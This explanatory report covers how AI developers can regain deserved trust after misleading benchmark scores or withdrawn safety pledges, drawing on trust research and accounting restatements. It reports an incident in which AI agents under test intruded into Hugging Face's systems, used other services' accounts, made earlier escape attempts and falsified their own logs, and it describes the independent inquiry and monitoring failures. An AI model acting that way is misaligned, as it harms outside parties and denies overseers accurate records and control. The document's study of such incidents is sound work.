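# How AI developers can rebuild trust after misrepresenting capabilities or safety

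## What it means to rebuild trust that is deserved

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra on a web page that reported a 4.2% hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes things up. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), archived copies show that the page gave the rate as 2% later that afternoon and as 4.2% again by the next evening. OpenAI told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimate of how the available model performs.

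The episode was small. Forlini reported no proof of intent to mislead, and some of the other revisions raised the scores of a competitor's models. Even so, a reader who noticed the changes had reason to doubt both the rate and the next number the company would publish. Correcting the page removes the doubt about the rate, but it does much less to restore trust in the company, which is what has to be rebuilt.

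Trust repair is anything a party does after a breach to raise trust in it again. AI developers mainly need it in two situations. A developer may publish test results that do not describe the product it released. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for its Llama 4 model "were fudged a little bit". A developer may also withdraw a safety promise that others relied on, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development under certain conditions.

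### Trust and the reliability behind it

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. This is the most common starting point in research on organisations. Put more plainly, you trust someone when you are willing to rely on their word or conduct even though being wrong would harm you.

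A hospital that buys an AI model only after running its own tests is cooperating with the developer without trusting its figures. A developer can also be predictable without being trusted. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news. Everyone knows what the boss will do, so nobody volunteers bad news. Similarly, if a developer always publishes its luckiest test run, buyers can learn to adjust its numbers downward, but that doesn't make them willing to rely on those numbers.

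Trust is an attitude of the person who relies. Trustworthiness is a property of the party relied upon, and the two can come apart. Some people, as Mayer and colleagues observe, repeatedly trust where most others would agree that the situation does not warrant it, while others hold back whatever the circumstances. Warranted trust is trust that matches how reliable the trusted party really is. For an AI developer's published claims the possibilities are these:

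| | The claims are reliable | The claims are not reliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders trust them** | Warranted trust | Misplaced trust: people act on wrong information |
| **Outsiders do not trust them** | Needless distrust: people ignore sound information | Warranted distrust |

People will often, and rightly, distrust a developer whose published results turn out to be wrong. A good apology or publicity campaign can restore their trust without any change in how the developer tests its models, but that trust would be misplaced. Better testing makes the developer's claims reliable, but outsiders may still distrust it needlessly for years because they cannot see the improvement. Regaining trust and deserving it therefore take separate work. The developer also has a commercial reason to work only on regaining trust, since customers pay the same prices whether or not their trust is deserved.

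The table simplifies trustworthiness, which Mayer and colleagues treat as a continuum. A developer can also be reliable about its mathematics scores but unreliable about its safety promises.

Most experiments on trust repair measure whether people trust the other party more, not whether that party has become more trustworthy. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) define repair efforts as activities that aim to make a person's beliefs about the other party, and willingness to rely on it, more positive after a perceived violation. This definition doesn't require the other party to deserve the trust, so a convincing lie about what happened would count as a successful repair. Anyone who takes advice from this research has to ask whether each method that raised trust would have worked just as well for someone who didn't deserve it.

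Kim and colleagues also explain why repairing trust tends to be harder than building it. People commonly extend a fair amount of trust to strangers because they assume they have no reason not to. A breach destroys that assumption, so trust can fall below its starting level. The offender then has to overcome negative expectations while the breach is still fresh in people's minds.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

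Mayer and colleagues reduce the many qualities that earlier literature linked to trustworthiness to three: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that lets a party perform within a particular domain, so an excellent analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the person relying on it, apart from its own profit. Integrity means that the party holds to a set of principles and that the person relying on it finds those principles acceptable. A company that consistently pursues profit at all costs is following a principle, but it lacks integrity in the eyes of someone who rejects that principle.

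A developer can have some of the qualities that make it trustworthy and lack others. For example, it may be very good at training models but poor at evaluating them, or it may report every result honestly but care little about the people its models could harm.

Mayer and colleagues modelled one individual's trust in another inside an organisation, so applying their model to the public's trust in a company is a stretch. But they propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the parties have dealt with each other enough to judge benevolence. Most people never get past that stage with an AI developer, so their trust may depend more on whether they think it is honest than on whether they think it means well.

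Research on trust repair usually focuses on two of the qualities, ability (which it calls competence) and integrity. People read a competence breach as a sign of lacking skill or care, and an integrity breach as a sign of dishonesty or broken principle. OpenAI's launch video for GPT-5 contained a competence breach, a performance chart in which a printed number did not match the height of its bar. The corrected chart changed the number and left the bar alone, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* took this as a sign of a mere mistake, though a complacent one. People judged Anthropic's policy change more harshly. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments.

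Both definitions depend on how people interpret the event, and interpretations differ. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are not unusual, because the model and the test set-up are still changing in the last days before a launch. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that a company can rerun its tests very quickly and that doing so helps its marketing. How much trust a developer loses depends on which interpretation people accept, though it should depend on what actually happened.

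### Why one lie outweighs one mistake

People weigh evidence about skill and evidence about honesty differently. Kim and colleagues explain why with a model of how people infer character, which the psychologists Reeder and Brewer published in 1979. A highly skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, but an unskilled person can only perform badly, so one success reveals more about skill than one failure does. People assume that a dishonest person will sometimes tell the truth, when it benefits them or when someone is watching, but that an honest person will never lie. They therefore infer much more about someone's honesty from one lie than from one truthful statement. Kim and colleagues give the examples of a baseball player whom people consider a home-run hitter after a single home run, and an employee whom they consider an embezzler after a single theft.

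A lie can reduce trust much more than an honest mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider is 90% confident that a developer is skilled and 90% confident that it is honest. Suppose also that a skilled team publishes a wrong figure in 10% of its launches and an unskilled team in 30%. By Bayes' rule, one wrong figure triples the odds that the team is unskilled, so confidence in its skill drops from 90% to 75%. If an honest developer lies in 0.1% of launches and a dishonest one in 10%, one lie multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 100, and confidence in the developer's honesty drops from 90% to about 8%.

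Trust in a developer's honesty also takes longer to rebuild than trust in its skill. Honest and dishonest developers both make truthful launches most of the time (99.9% against 90%), so each one improves the odds that the developer is honest by a factor of only 1.11. The developer would need about 44 in a row to return to its original odds. After the wrong figure, four or five correct ones would be enough, as would a single feat beyond the reach of an unskilled team.

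This calculation assumes that honest parties lie only 0.1% of the time. Kim and colleagues present this as something people intuitively believe, but the intuition may be wrong. If otherwise honest developers slightly distort a result in 2% of launches because of pressure to meet a release date, one lie leaves confidence at 64% rather than 8%.

There is more room for doubt when the liar is a company. The theory concerns a person's character, and Kim and colleagues limited their experiments to cases where the parties had little prior contact. Forlini describes how different research teams at OpenAI calculate different metrics and send them to a central team for publication. A false number from one research team is strong evidence about that team and its supervisors, but weaker evidence about the rest of the company, unless the company knew the number was false and published it anyway.

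The outsider in the arithmetic also knows for certain that someone lied. Real outsiders often have only an accusation, and an unproven one is enough to reduce trust, even among people the alleged act did not harm. *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups* (Kim, Cooper and colleagues, 2012) notes in its survey of earlier work that judgments after a breach can lean too far towards distrust when people have not thought the information through.

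Leniency towards mistakes has limits, because a single failure can do great damage even though it is weak evidence of incompetence. Even a skilled safety team can overlook a dangerous capability. Inspections have limits too. A developer's good conduct while inspectors are present is little evidence of its honesty, although the inspectors may learn a good deal about whether its figures are accurate.

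### Benchmarks, harnesses and safety frameworks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Its maker tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many moves people need.

A model takes such a test through a harness, meaning the software, tools and settings that connect it to the tasks and control what it can remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives results for two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. Astra's best score with this harness was 62.7%. The other uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense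 long histories. Astra reached 99.9% with it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the test setup lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep working out the game again. Preserving the reasoning and condensing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

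Both of Astra's scores are correct, but a comparison of correct scores can still mislead. Many news reports set Astra's 99.9% beside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the lower score came from the standard harness.

Scores can also mislead because of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. In October 2026, the firm Artificial Analysis released a new version of its influential Intelligence Index, in which about 60% of the test relies on private questions or withheld answers. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to ninth. The drop does not prove contamination. The physicist Stephen Hsu suggested another explanation, that Chinese developers had given mathematics and science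 a low priority.

A safety framework sets out how a developer will assess and manage severe risks. It usually contains safety commitments, which are public statements that the developer will or will not do something to limit risk. Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that February, has chapters on a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and governance. Anthropic had issued three further revisions by the end of May.

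A benchmark score reports a past result, so it can already be wrong when it is published, whereas a company can make a commitment sincerely and break it later. Commitments also have effects beyond the company that makes them. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

### The comparison with restated accounts

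In an accounting restatement, a company formally corrects accounts it has already published. The cause may be an error or an irregularity, the accountants' word for an intentional misstatement. Restated accounts closely resemble a faulty benchmark result, because in both cases an organisation publishes a number about itself, outsiders who cannot easily check it use it to make decisions, and the number later proves wrong. Restatements have happened often enough for researchers to study what companies did next and whether investors believed them again, but AI has no comparable record yet.

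One weakness in the comparison is that AI test results have no binding accounting standard. ARC Prize defends its minimal harness as the fair basis for comparing developers, while OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use the settings in its own products, and no authority can rule between them. Pearl notes that Artificial Analysis, whose index reshuffled the rankings in October, is a private firm and not a standards body. The industry has not even adopted a rule that companies should say what changed in a test when they revise a score, though Chen would like it to. Auditors can check a set of accounts against the rules, but for a benchmark score, they can often check only whether the developer truthfully described how it obtained the number.

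The other difference is who bears the loss. Financial accounts are written mainly for investors and lenders, who can sell their shares or refuse the next loan. Safety claims often concern people who are not customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model's help. They have no shares to sell or subscription to cancel, so a recovery in a developer's share price or sales is weak evidence that they have reason to trust it.

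## Finding out what went wrong, and whether it was error or intent

A developer has to know why a statement was wrong before it can choose a remedy. If the test software lost part of the model's working memory, the developer needs better software and a second check before publication. If someone ran the test twenty times and published the best run, better software won't stop the people who approved that figure from approving another like it.

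Explaining too early can also produce a second false statement. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Forlini recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. According to its technical report, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July. A spokesperson who denied any involvement on 17 July would therefore have made a false statement in good faith.

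The developer has to preserve the evidence until someone can examine it. For a benchmark score, the evidence consists of the records of every run (including the unpublished ones), the harness settings, the exact model version and the messages in which staff approved the figure. Rerunning the test later can show what the model scores, but not what staff knew when they published the figure.

### How accounting researchers tell errors from irregularities

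Researchers who study restated accounts have to judge intent from outside. They cannot question the finance chief, and companies seldom volunteer that they lied. Leone, Hennes and Miller (2008), in *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research*, proposed a rule that relies on public documents. They class a restatement as an irregularity if it meets at least one of these conditions:

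- The company uses the word "fraud" or "irregularity", or a variant, to describe the misstatement.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, or the Department of Justice investigates it.
- Someone else investigates it independently, for example on behalf of the board's audit committee.

They treat every other restatement as an error.

Leone and colleagues found that share prices fell 14% on average when companies announced irregularities and 2% when they announced errors. Most of the irregularities led to class-action lawsuits alleging fraud, but only one of the errors did.

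These results support the rule, but they do not prove that it detects intent. Investors read the same announcements as the researchers, and a share price will fall when a company mentions fraud, whether or not a court later finds any. Shareholders are also more likely to sue after a large fall because they have more money to recover. The 14% therefore includes expected fines and legal costs as well as lost trust.

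The paper mainly examined executive turnover. Chief executives and finance chiefs left much more often after irregularities than after errors, so a study that mixes the two will misjudge how boards respond. *A changing of the guard* (Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues, 2006) found that chief executives and finance chiefs of companies with material restatements were more than twice as likely to leave as those of similar companies. Yet Compliance Week reported that the vast majority of restating companies replace nobody, because boards know that most restatements come from unintended mistakes. Both can be true if departures are concentrated in the serious cases. *CEO turnover around earnings restatements and fraud*, which examined restatements from 1996 to 1999, provides some evidence that they are. It found that more severe restatements made a change of chief executive more likely, and that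 companies that changed their chief executive were more likely to face SEC enforcement later.

Intent is one of several factors that affect how far a company's share price falls when it restates its accounts. Palmrose, Richardson and Scholz (2004), in *Determinants of market reactions to restatement announcements*, examined 403 restatements announced between 1995 and 1999 and found that share prices fell by an average of about 9% over two days. The fall was larger when the restatement involved fraud, affected more accounts or reduced reported income. Agrawal and Chadha (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, report that an earlier version of the same research also found a larger fall when the auditors had initiated the correction. One plausible reason is that investors wondered whether the company would have come forward by itself.

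Losses varied widely around the average. Agrawal and Chadha report a median fall of 4.6%, so half the companies lost less than that, and a minority with very large losses raised the average. Similarly, an equal mix of the irregularities and errors in the study by Leone and colleagues would have averaged −8%, which is not typical of either group.

Reactions also change over time. The U.S. Treasury's study of restatements from 1997 to 2006 found that investors' reactions became much weaker from 2001, while restatements became more common. More of the restatements may have been minor, or investors may have grown used to them. If AI developers start to correct their scores every month, a calm response to one correction will be hard to interpret for the same reason.

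### Questions to ask about an AI developer

The accounting rule works poorly for AI companies if outsiders apply it unchanged. Two of its three conditions require an investigation, and no agency routinely investigates benchmark scores, so almost every false score would count as an error. The rule would also favour a developer that refuses to investigate itself over one that calls in outsiders. It makes more sense to ask directly about the facts an investigation would try to establish.

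A misstatement is intentional only if someone responsible for it knew it was false. At OpenAI, where figures pass through more than one team, an investigator would have to ask what each team knew when it passed the figure on. An honest error becomes a deliberate misstatement after publication if someone who could correct it learns of it and leaves it in place. The time between discovery and correction is therefore important evidence, and a developer that wants others to believe it acted in good faith should publish both dates.

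Ralph Ferrara, a former general counsel of the SEC, told Compliance Week that honest mistakes or mere negligence cause the overwhelming majority of financial restatements. He distinguished these from the work of people who act recklessly and knowingly. If a team suspects contamination and decides not to check for it, its conduct is worse than a typing error, even though it has not lied about a known fact. American courts generally treat recklessness as enough for securities fraud. An investigator should report such conduct separately, because calling it an error would excuse it and the evidence does not show a lie.

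**Was the tested model the released one?** Meta entered an unreleased version of Llama 4 in a public ranking. A mismatch can be innocent, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch. It looks worse if the developer knew about the difference, expected it to raise the score and gave customers no way to get the tested version. The same applies to test settings, since a high score from a special harness is of little use to customers who cannot switch on the same features.

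Mistakes that all favour the company can be evidence of intent. Suppose a developer has corrected six figures, all of which had made its model look better than it was. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt, all six of an honest team's mistakes would favour the model only 1 time in 64. A team that deliberately skews its results might make favourable mistakes 95% of the time, in which case all six would favour the model about 74% of the time. With these invented numbers, the pattern multiplies the odds of intent by 47.

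Honest mistakes are rarely so balanced, however. Staff tend to recheck disappointing scores and accept pleasing ones, so more of the flattering mistakes reach publication. If 70% of an honest team's published mistakes are flattering, it will produce six flattering mistakes in a row about 12% of the time, and such a run raises the odds of intent only about sixfold. The developer would still have a fault to fix, since it should check good results as carefully as bad ones. An investigator can look for this fault by comparing how often staff reran tests after high and low scores.

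A footnote's placement and wording can help show whether a developer meant to inform readers or protect itself. A useful note is close to the figure and explains how the test differed from ordinary use. An accurate note can still mislead readers, as when Meta's small print described the tested version of Llama 4 as optimised for conversation without making clear that nobody could download it. If the claim would no longer impress anyone with the note printed in the headline, the developer probably had a reason to keep the note small.

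Notes about changes deserve similar attention. OpenAI updated its description of the Hugging Face incident several times, for instance to add that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such updates are not a failure of public reporting, but that silent changes would be. Dated corrections preserve a record of what the organisation knew at each point, which an investigator needs to work out who knew what.

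On the public evidence, five recent cases sort as follows.

| Case | Main evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch video | A printed number did not match its bar; any viewer could see this, and OpenAI corrected the number | Error |
| Llama 4 test results | Meta tested a version it had not released, and its departing chief AI scientist said the results "were fudged"; Meta denied having trained on test questions | Signs of an irregularity |
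| GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate | OpenAI changed 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day and described the changes as fixes; other revisions helped a competitor | Ambiguous |
| OpenAI's control of its agents before the Hugging Face attack | Its monitoring missed the attack for about a week; only OpenAI's own account covers what staff knew | Error, if that account is right |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause development | Anthropic withdrew the pledge deliberately and in public | Neither, because withdrawing a promise does not misstate a fact |

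The Astra case could probably be settled. OpenAI should have records that show which run produced the 2%, which version of the model that run used and who approved the change. If a different version produced the lower rate and someone mixed up the two, the 2% was an error. If the person who approved it already knew that 4.2% was the better estimate, it was an irregularity. Outsiders cannot tell which it was unless they can see the records.

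### Who should investigate

A developer can investigate itself, hire a firm to investigate, or let in outside researchers. OpenAI combined these approaches after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it was conducting a review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its findings.

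| | In-house review | Hired law firm | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | Low, since staff are examining colleagues and superiors | Moderate; the company pays, though a board committee may give the instructions | Higher if they take no fee, but they rely on the company for access |
| **Access** | Widest, including models, systems and staff | Documents and interviews; the firm may need technical experts | Whatever the company provides |
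| **Scope** | The company can widen or narrow it at any time | The client sets it | The two sides negotiate it |
| **Right to publish** | The company decides | The client decides | Depends on the agreement; the company may keep a right to redact |

An in-house team can start investigating within hours, and only it can contain an ongoing incident. But its findings are weak evidence of intent, because a company that had lied would also have reason to say it had made an honest mistake.

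A law firm is better suited than a group of machine-learning researchers to finding out who knew about a false figure, because it knows how to interview reluctant witnesses and compare their accounts with their emails. But its findings are harder to publish. Communications between lawyers and clients are normally confidential, and a company that publishes its lawyers' full report may provide evidence to people who want to sue it.

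In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the events for a committee of the new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the review but no fuller account. According to the summary, the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust and had no concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale concluded that the board had been entitled to remove Altman but that his conduct did not require it.

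The old board had questioned Altman's integrity by accusing him of a lack of candour. "A breakdown in trust" describes how the parties felt about each other and leaves open whether one had misled the other. Readers of the summary cannot tell which of Altman's statements WilmerHale examined or whether it found them accurate. More than two years later, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the review more or less a cover-up. The summary contains no evidence for that charge, but too little detail to refute it. If the review did clear Altman, OpenAI lost much of the benefit by publishing so little.

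### The terms of the METR and Redwood Research inquiry

OpenAI gave outsiders more access in 2026, when it let three researchers study the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined them on a contract with METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their investigation alongside their findings. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

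The two sides' agreement of 29 July limited the inquiry to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated and whether the benchmark had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

OpenAI also defined the period, from 26 June to 13 July. Almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later, which may be why Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover related misbehavior by agents during training, dating back to May, or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its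 internal investigation or its plans to prevent a recurrence.

All seven questions were about the agents, not about what OpenAI's employees knew, which warnings they had seen or how they responded. The inquiry could therefore reveal a lot about the models but almost nothing about whether the company's own failure was due to error, recklessness or intent.

#### Six days and three sets of data

OpenAI first planned to have the outside researchers on its premises for two days, then invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, for six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search the company's systems themselves or run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

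The extra visits mattered because the first data were incomplete. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned) and later added about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers randomly sampled 100 messages that agents had sent to one another. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

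For the last visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. This time it selected them with a simple search similar to one the researchers had proposed. The researchers repeated their test and connected 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the collection. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimate that the final data contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel.

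Other inquiries could copy this test. Whoever supplies the evidence can bias the result by choosing it, even without meaning to, and investigators can measure that bias by comparing the supplied evidence with a random sample from a separate record. The test also changed the findings here. The researchers learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying small parts of their own records. A report written after the two days originally planned would have missed this, although concealment was one of the seven questions.

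#### Redactions and the company's own report

The agreement guaranteed the researchers' right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public, and it did so to protect what it regarded as intellectual property, including details of how it had trained the main model. It also limited the public report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than a hundred. The researchers paraphrased some of the rest.

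The researchers state at the front of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is a sensible safeguard, since readers can't judge the importance of a missing passage. But readers still have to trust the researchers, who were negotiating the wording of the redactions with OpenAI.

OpenAI sent comments or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August. Some comments went beyond confidential material, and the researchers changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

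Both sides published their reports on 26 August. By Forlini's count, the researchers' report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37. OpenAI covered the whole sequence of events, including periods the outside researchers could not examine, and acknowledged that with hindsight some early signals could have led to a faster response. It did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the company's report for containing almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees. The lack of employees' reasoning matters more for judging intent, because it leaves unexplained why staff did not act on the early signals.

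The outside researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work. Because the two documents came out at the same time, readers could easily think that one had verified the other. The public still relies mainly on OpenAI for the dates when it detected the attack and identified its own agents as the cause.

### The dispute over the inquiry's independence

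Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand transcripts to review, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to delegate most of the reading to AI. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers reported that it overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out. They warned that this reliance on AI could weaken the investigation, a point Perrigo (2026) also highlights in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*.

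Readers on LessWrong asked whether the researchers could have used models from other companies. Using them for even part of the work would have been a useful check, because a rival's model would have been less likely to share the same blind spots. But it might have required OpenAI to let confidential transcripts leave its systems.

Another limit was that METR's work depends on good relations with developers. The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they acknowledge that this influenced their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. This conflict of interest is similar to that of an auditor paid by its client, so METR's refusal of payment removed only part of the problem.

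Critics objected mainly to the terms of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the public deserved answers to several questions, and cited Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, in support. It asked why the researchers got only six days, why OpenAI restricted them to the attack on Hugging Face, leaving out the earlier escape attempts and the aftermath, and why they could not use the model mainly responsible. It also asked why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs.

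The complaint about scope is the most serious, because more time would not have let the researchers answer questions they had agreed to leave alone. The complaint about time is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI tripled the original allowance and the researchers worked on their drafts between visits. Even so, they lacked time to read some of the analysis their AI tools produced. Wijk and colleagues attribute some of the missing logs to technical resets that erased recent activity, but they could not account for all of them.

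A commenter on LessWrong went further and argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the researchers again. Another commenter, who also found the restrictions surprising, pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the researchers return twice when their initial access proved insufficient. The researchers called the exercise an excellent precedent. The inquiry was more independent in reaching its conclusions than in choosing its questions. The researchers tested the data they received, forced a correction when it fell short and reported findings that embarrassed the company, but OpenAI set the period, had to agree to every question and controlled the evidence.

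### METR's case for regular root-cause inquiries

Just before the agreement with OpenAI, METR had proposed a more ambitious approach, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. Developers would keep a systematic log of cases in which agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents involving agents from several major developers, which suggests that companies will need a standing procedure.

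Investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to search the training data for earlier examples of the same conduct. Ideally, they could remove parts of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappeared. This would come closest to proving a cause, because it would compare the model's behaviour with and without the suspected data.

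At OpenAI, the researchers obtained interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts. They could not run the main model, and the agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. They established much of what the agents had done and partly why, but not how OpenAI had ended up with agents that would behave that way. Nobody outside the company can yet judge whether its remedies address the root cause.

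METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits this description of a first stage. Before any incident, a developer could commit to both stages and settle the investigators' access and publication rights. If it negotiates these terms afterward, it will be tempted to exclude the most damaging questions. Giving outside evaluators standing access would make these commitments easier to keep.

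METR's proposal also concentrates on how models behave. To investigate a false benchmark score or a misleading safety claim, investigators must find out what people did, which requires emails, approval records and interviews without managers present. Machine-learning researchers could check the test runs while lawyers establish who approved the score or claim, provided both groups can publish their findings.

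All of this relies on the developer's consent. One LessWrong commenter wanted companies to grant the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates a crash, and suggested legislation to compel them if they refuse. OpenAI already faces a Senate inquiry, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, so they could ask what OpenAI's staff knew without needing OpenAI to agree to the question.

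## The first public statement: admitting, denying or staying silent

A thorough investigation takes weeks, but a developer usually has to respond publicly on the first day. It can admit the fault, deny it or decline to comment. Since 2004, researchers have tested these responses on more than 2,000 people, most of them students. Some of the results suggest that honesty does not always restore trust.

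### A job candidate and a tax return

In a 2004 study that later ones built on, Kim and colleagues asked 200 students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter confronted the candidate with hearsay that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains at her previous firm. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough (a competence breach), and others that she had done it on purpose (an integrity breach). The candidate then either took responsibility, apologised and promised that it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics.

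A second experiment, with 444 students, added proof. After the interview, the students read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found the candidate guilty or cleared her. These are the average ratings from both experiments, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Accusation and evidence | Integrity, after apology | Integrity, after denial | Likelihood of hiring, after apology | Likelihood of hiring, after denial |
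|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake, unproven | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Deliberate, unproven | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Mistake, found guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate, found guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Mistake, cleared | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Deliberate, cleared | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

While the accusation was unproven, an apology worked better for a mistake and a denial worked better for dishonesty. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the extra weight people give to evidence of dishonesty. An apology promises better conduct in both cases, but after dishonesty it also confirms that the accused was dishonest, which is what matters most to the listener.

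Neither a denial nor an apology repaired the damage completely. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation of deliberate misfiling lowered the likelihood of hiring from 4.84 to 2.00. In the main experiment, the likelihood of hiring was 4.45 after a denial and 3.57 after an apology.

The board's ruling badly damaged the reputation of candidates who had denied a mistake. Candidates who had admitted not knowing the tax rules kept an integrity rating of 4.60, while the rating of those who had falsely denied it fell to 2.62. Students gave almost the same rating, 2.63, to a candidate who admitted misfiling the return on purpose, so lying about an honest mistake looked about as dishonest as deliberate cheating that was later admitted.

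When the misfiling was deliberate, however, a false denial did not lower her integrity rating (2.72 against 2.63). The students had presumably already decided that she was dishonest, so they learned little from the lie. But they were much less willing to hire her (2.82) than a candidate who had confessed (4.07). Kim and colleagues call it irrational to penalise people who lie about their guilt little more than people who admit it, and advise managers to create stronger incentives for honesty.

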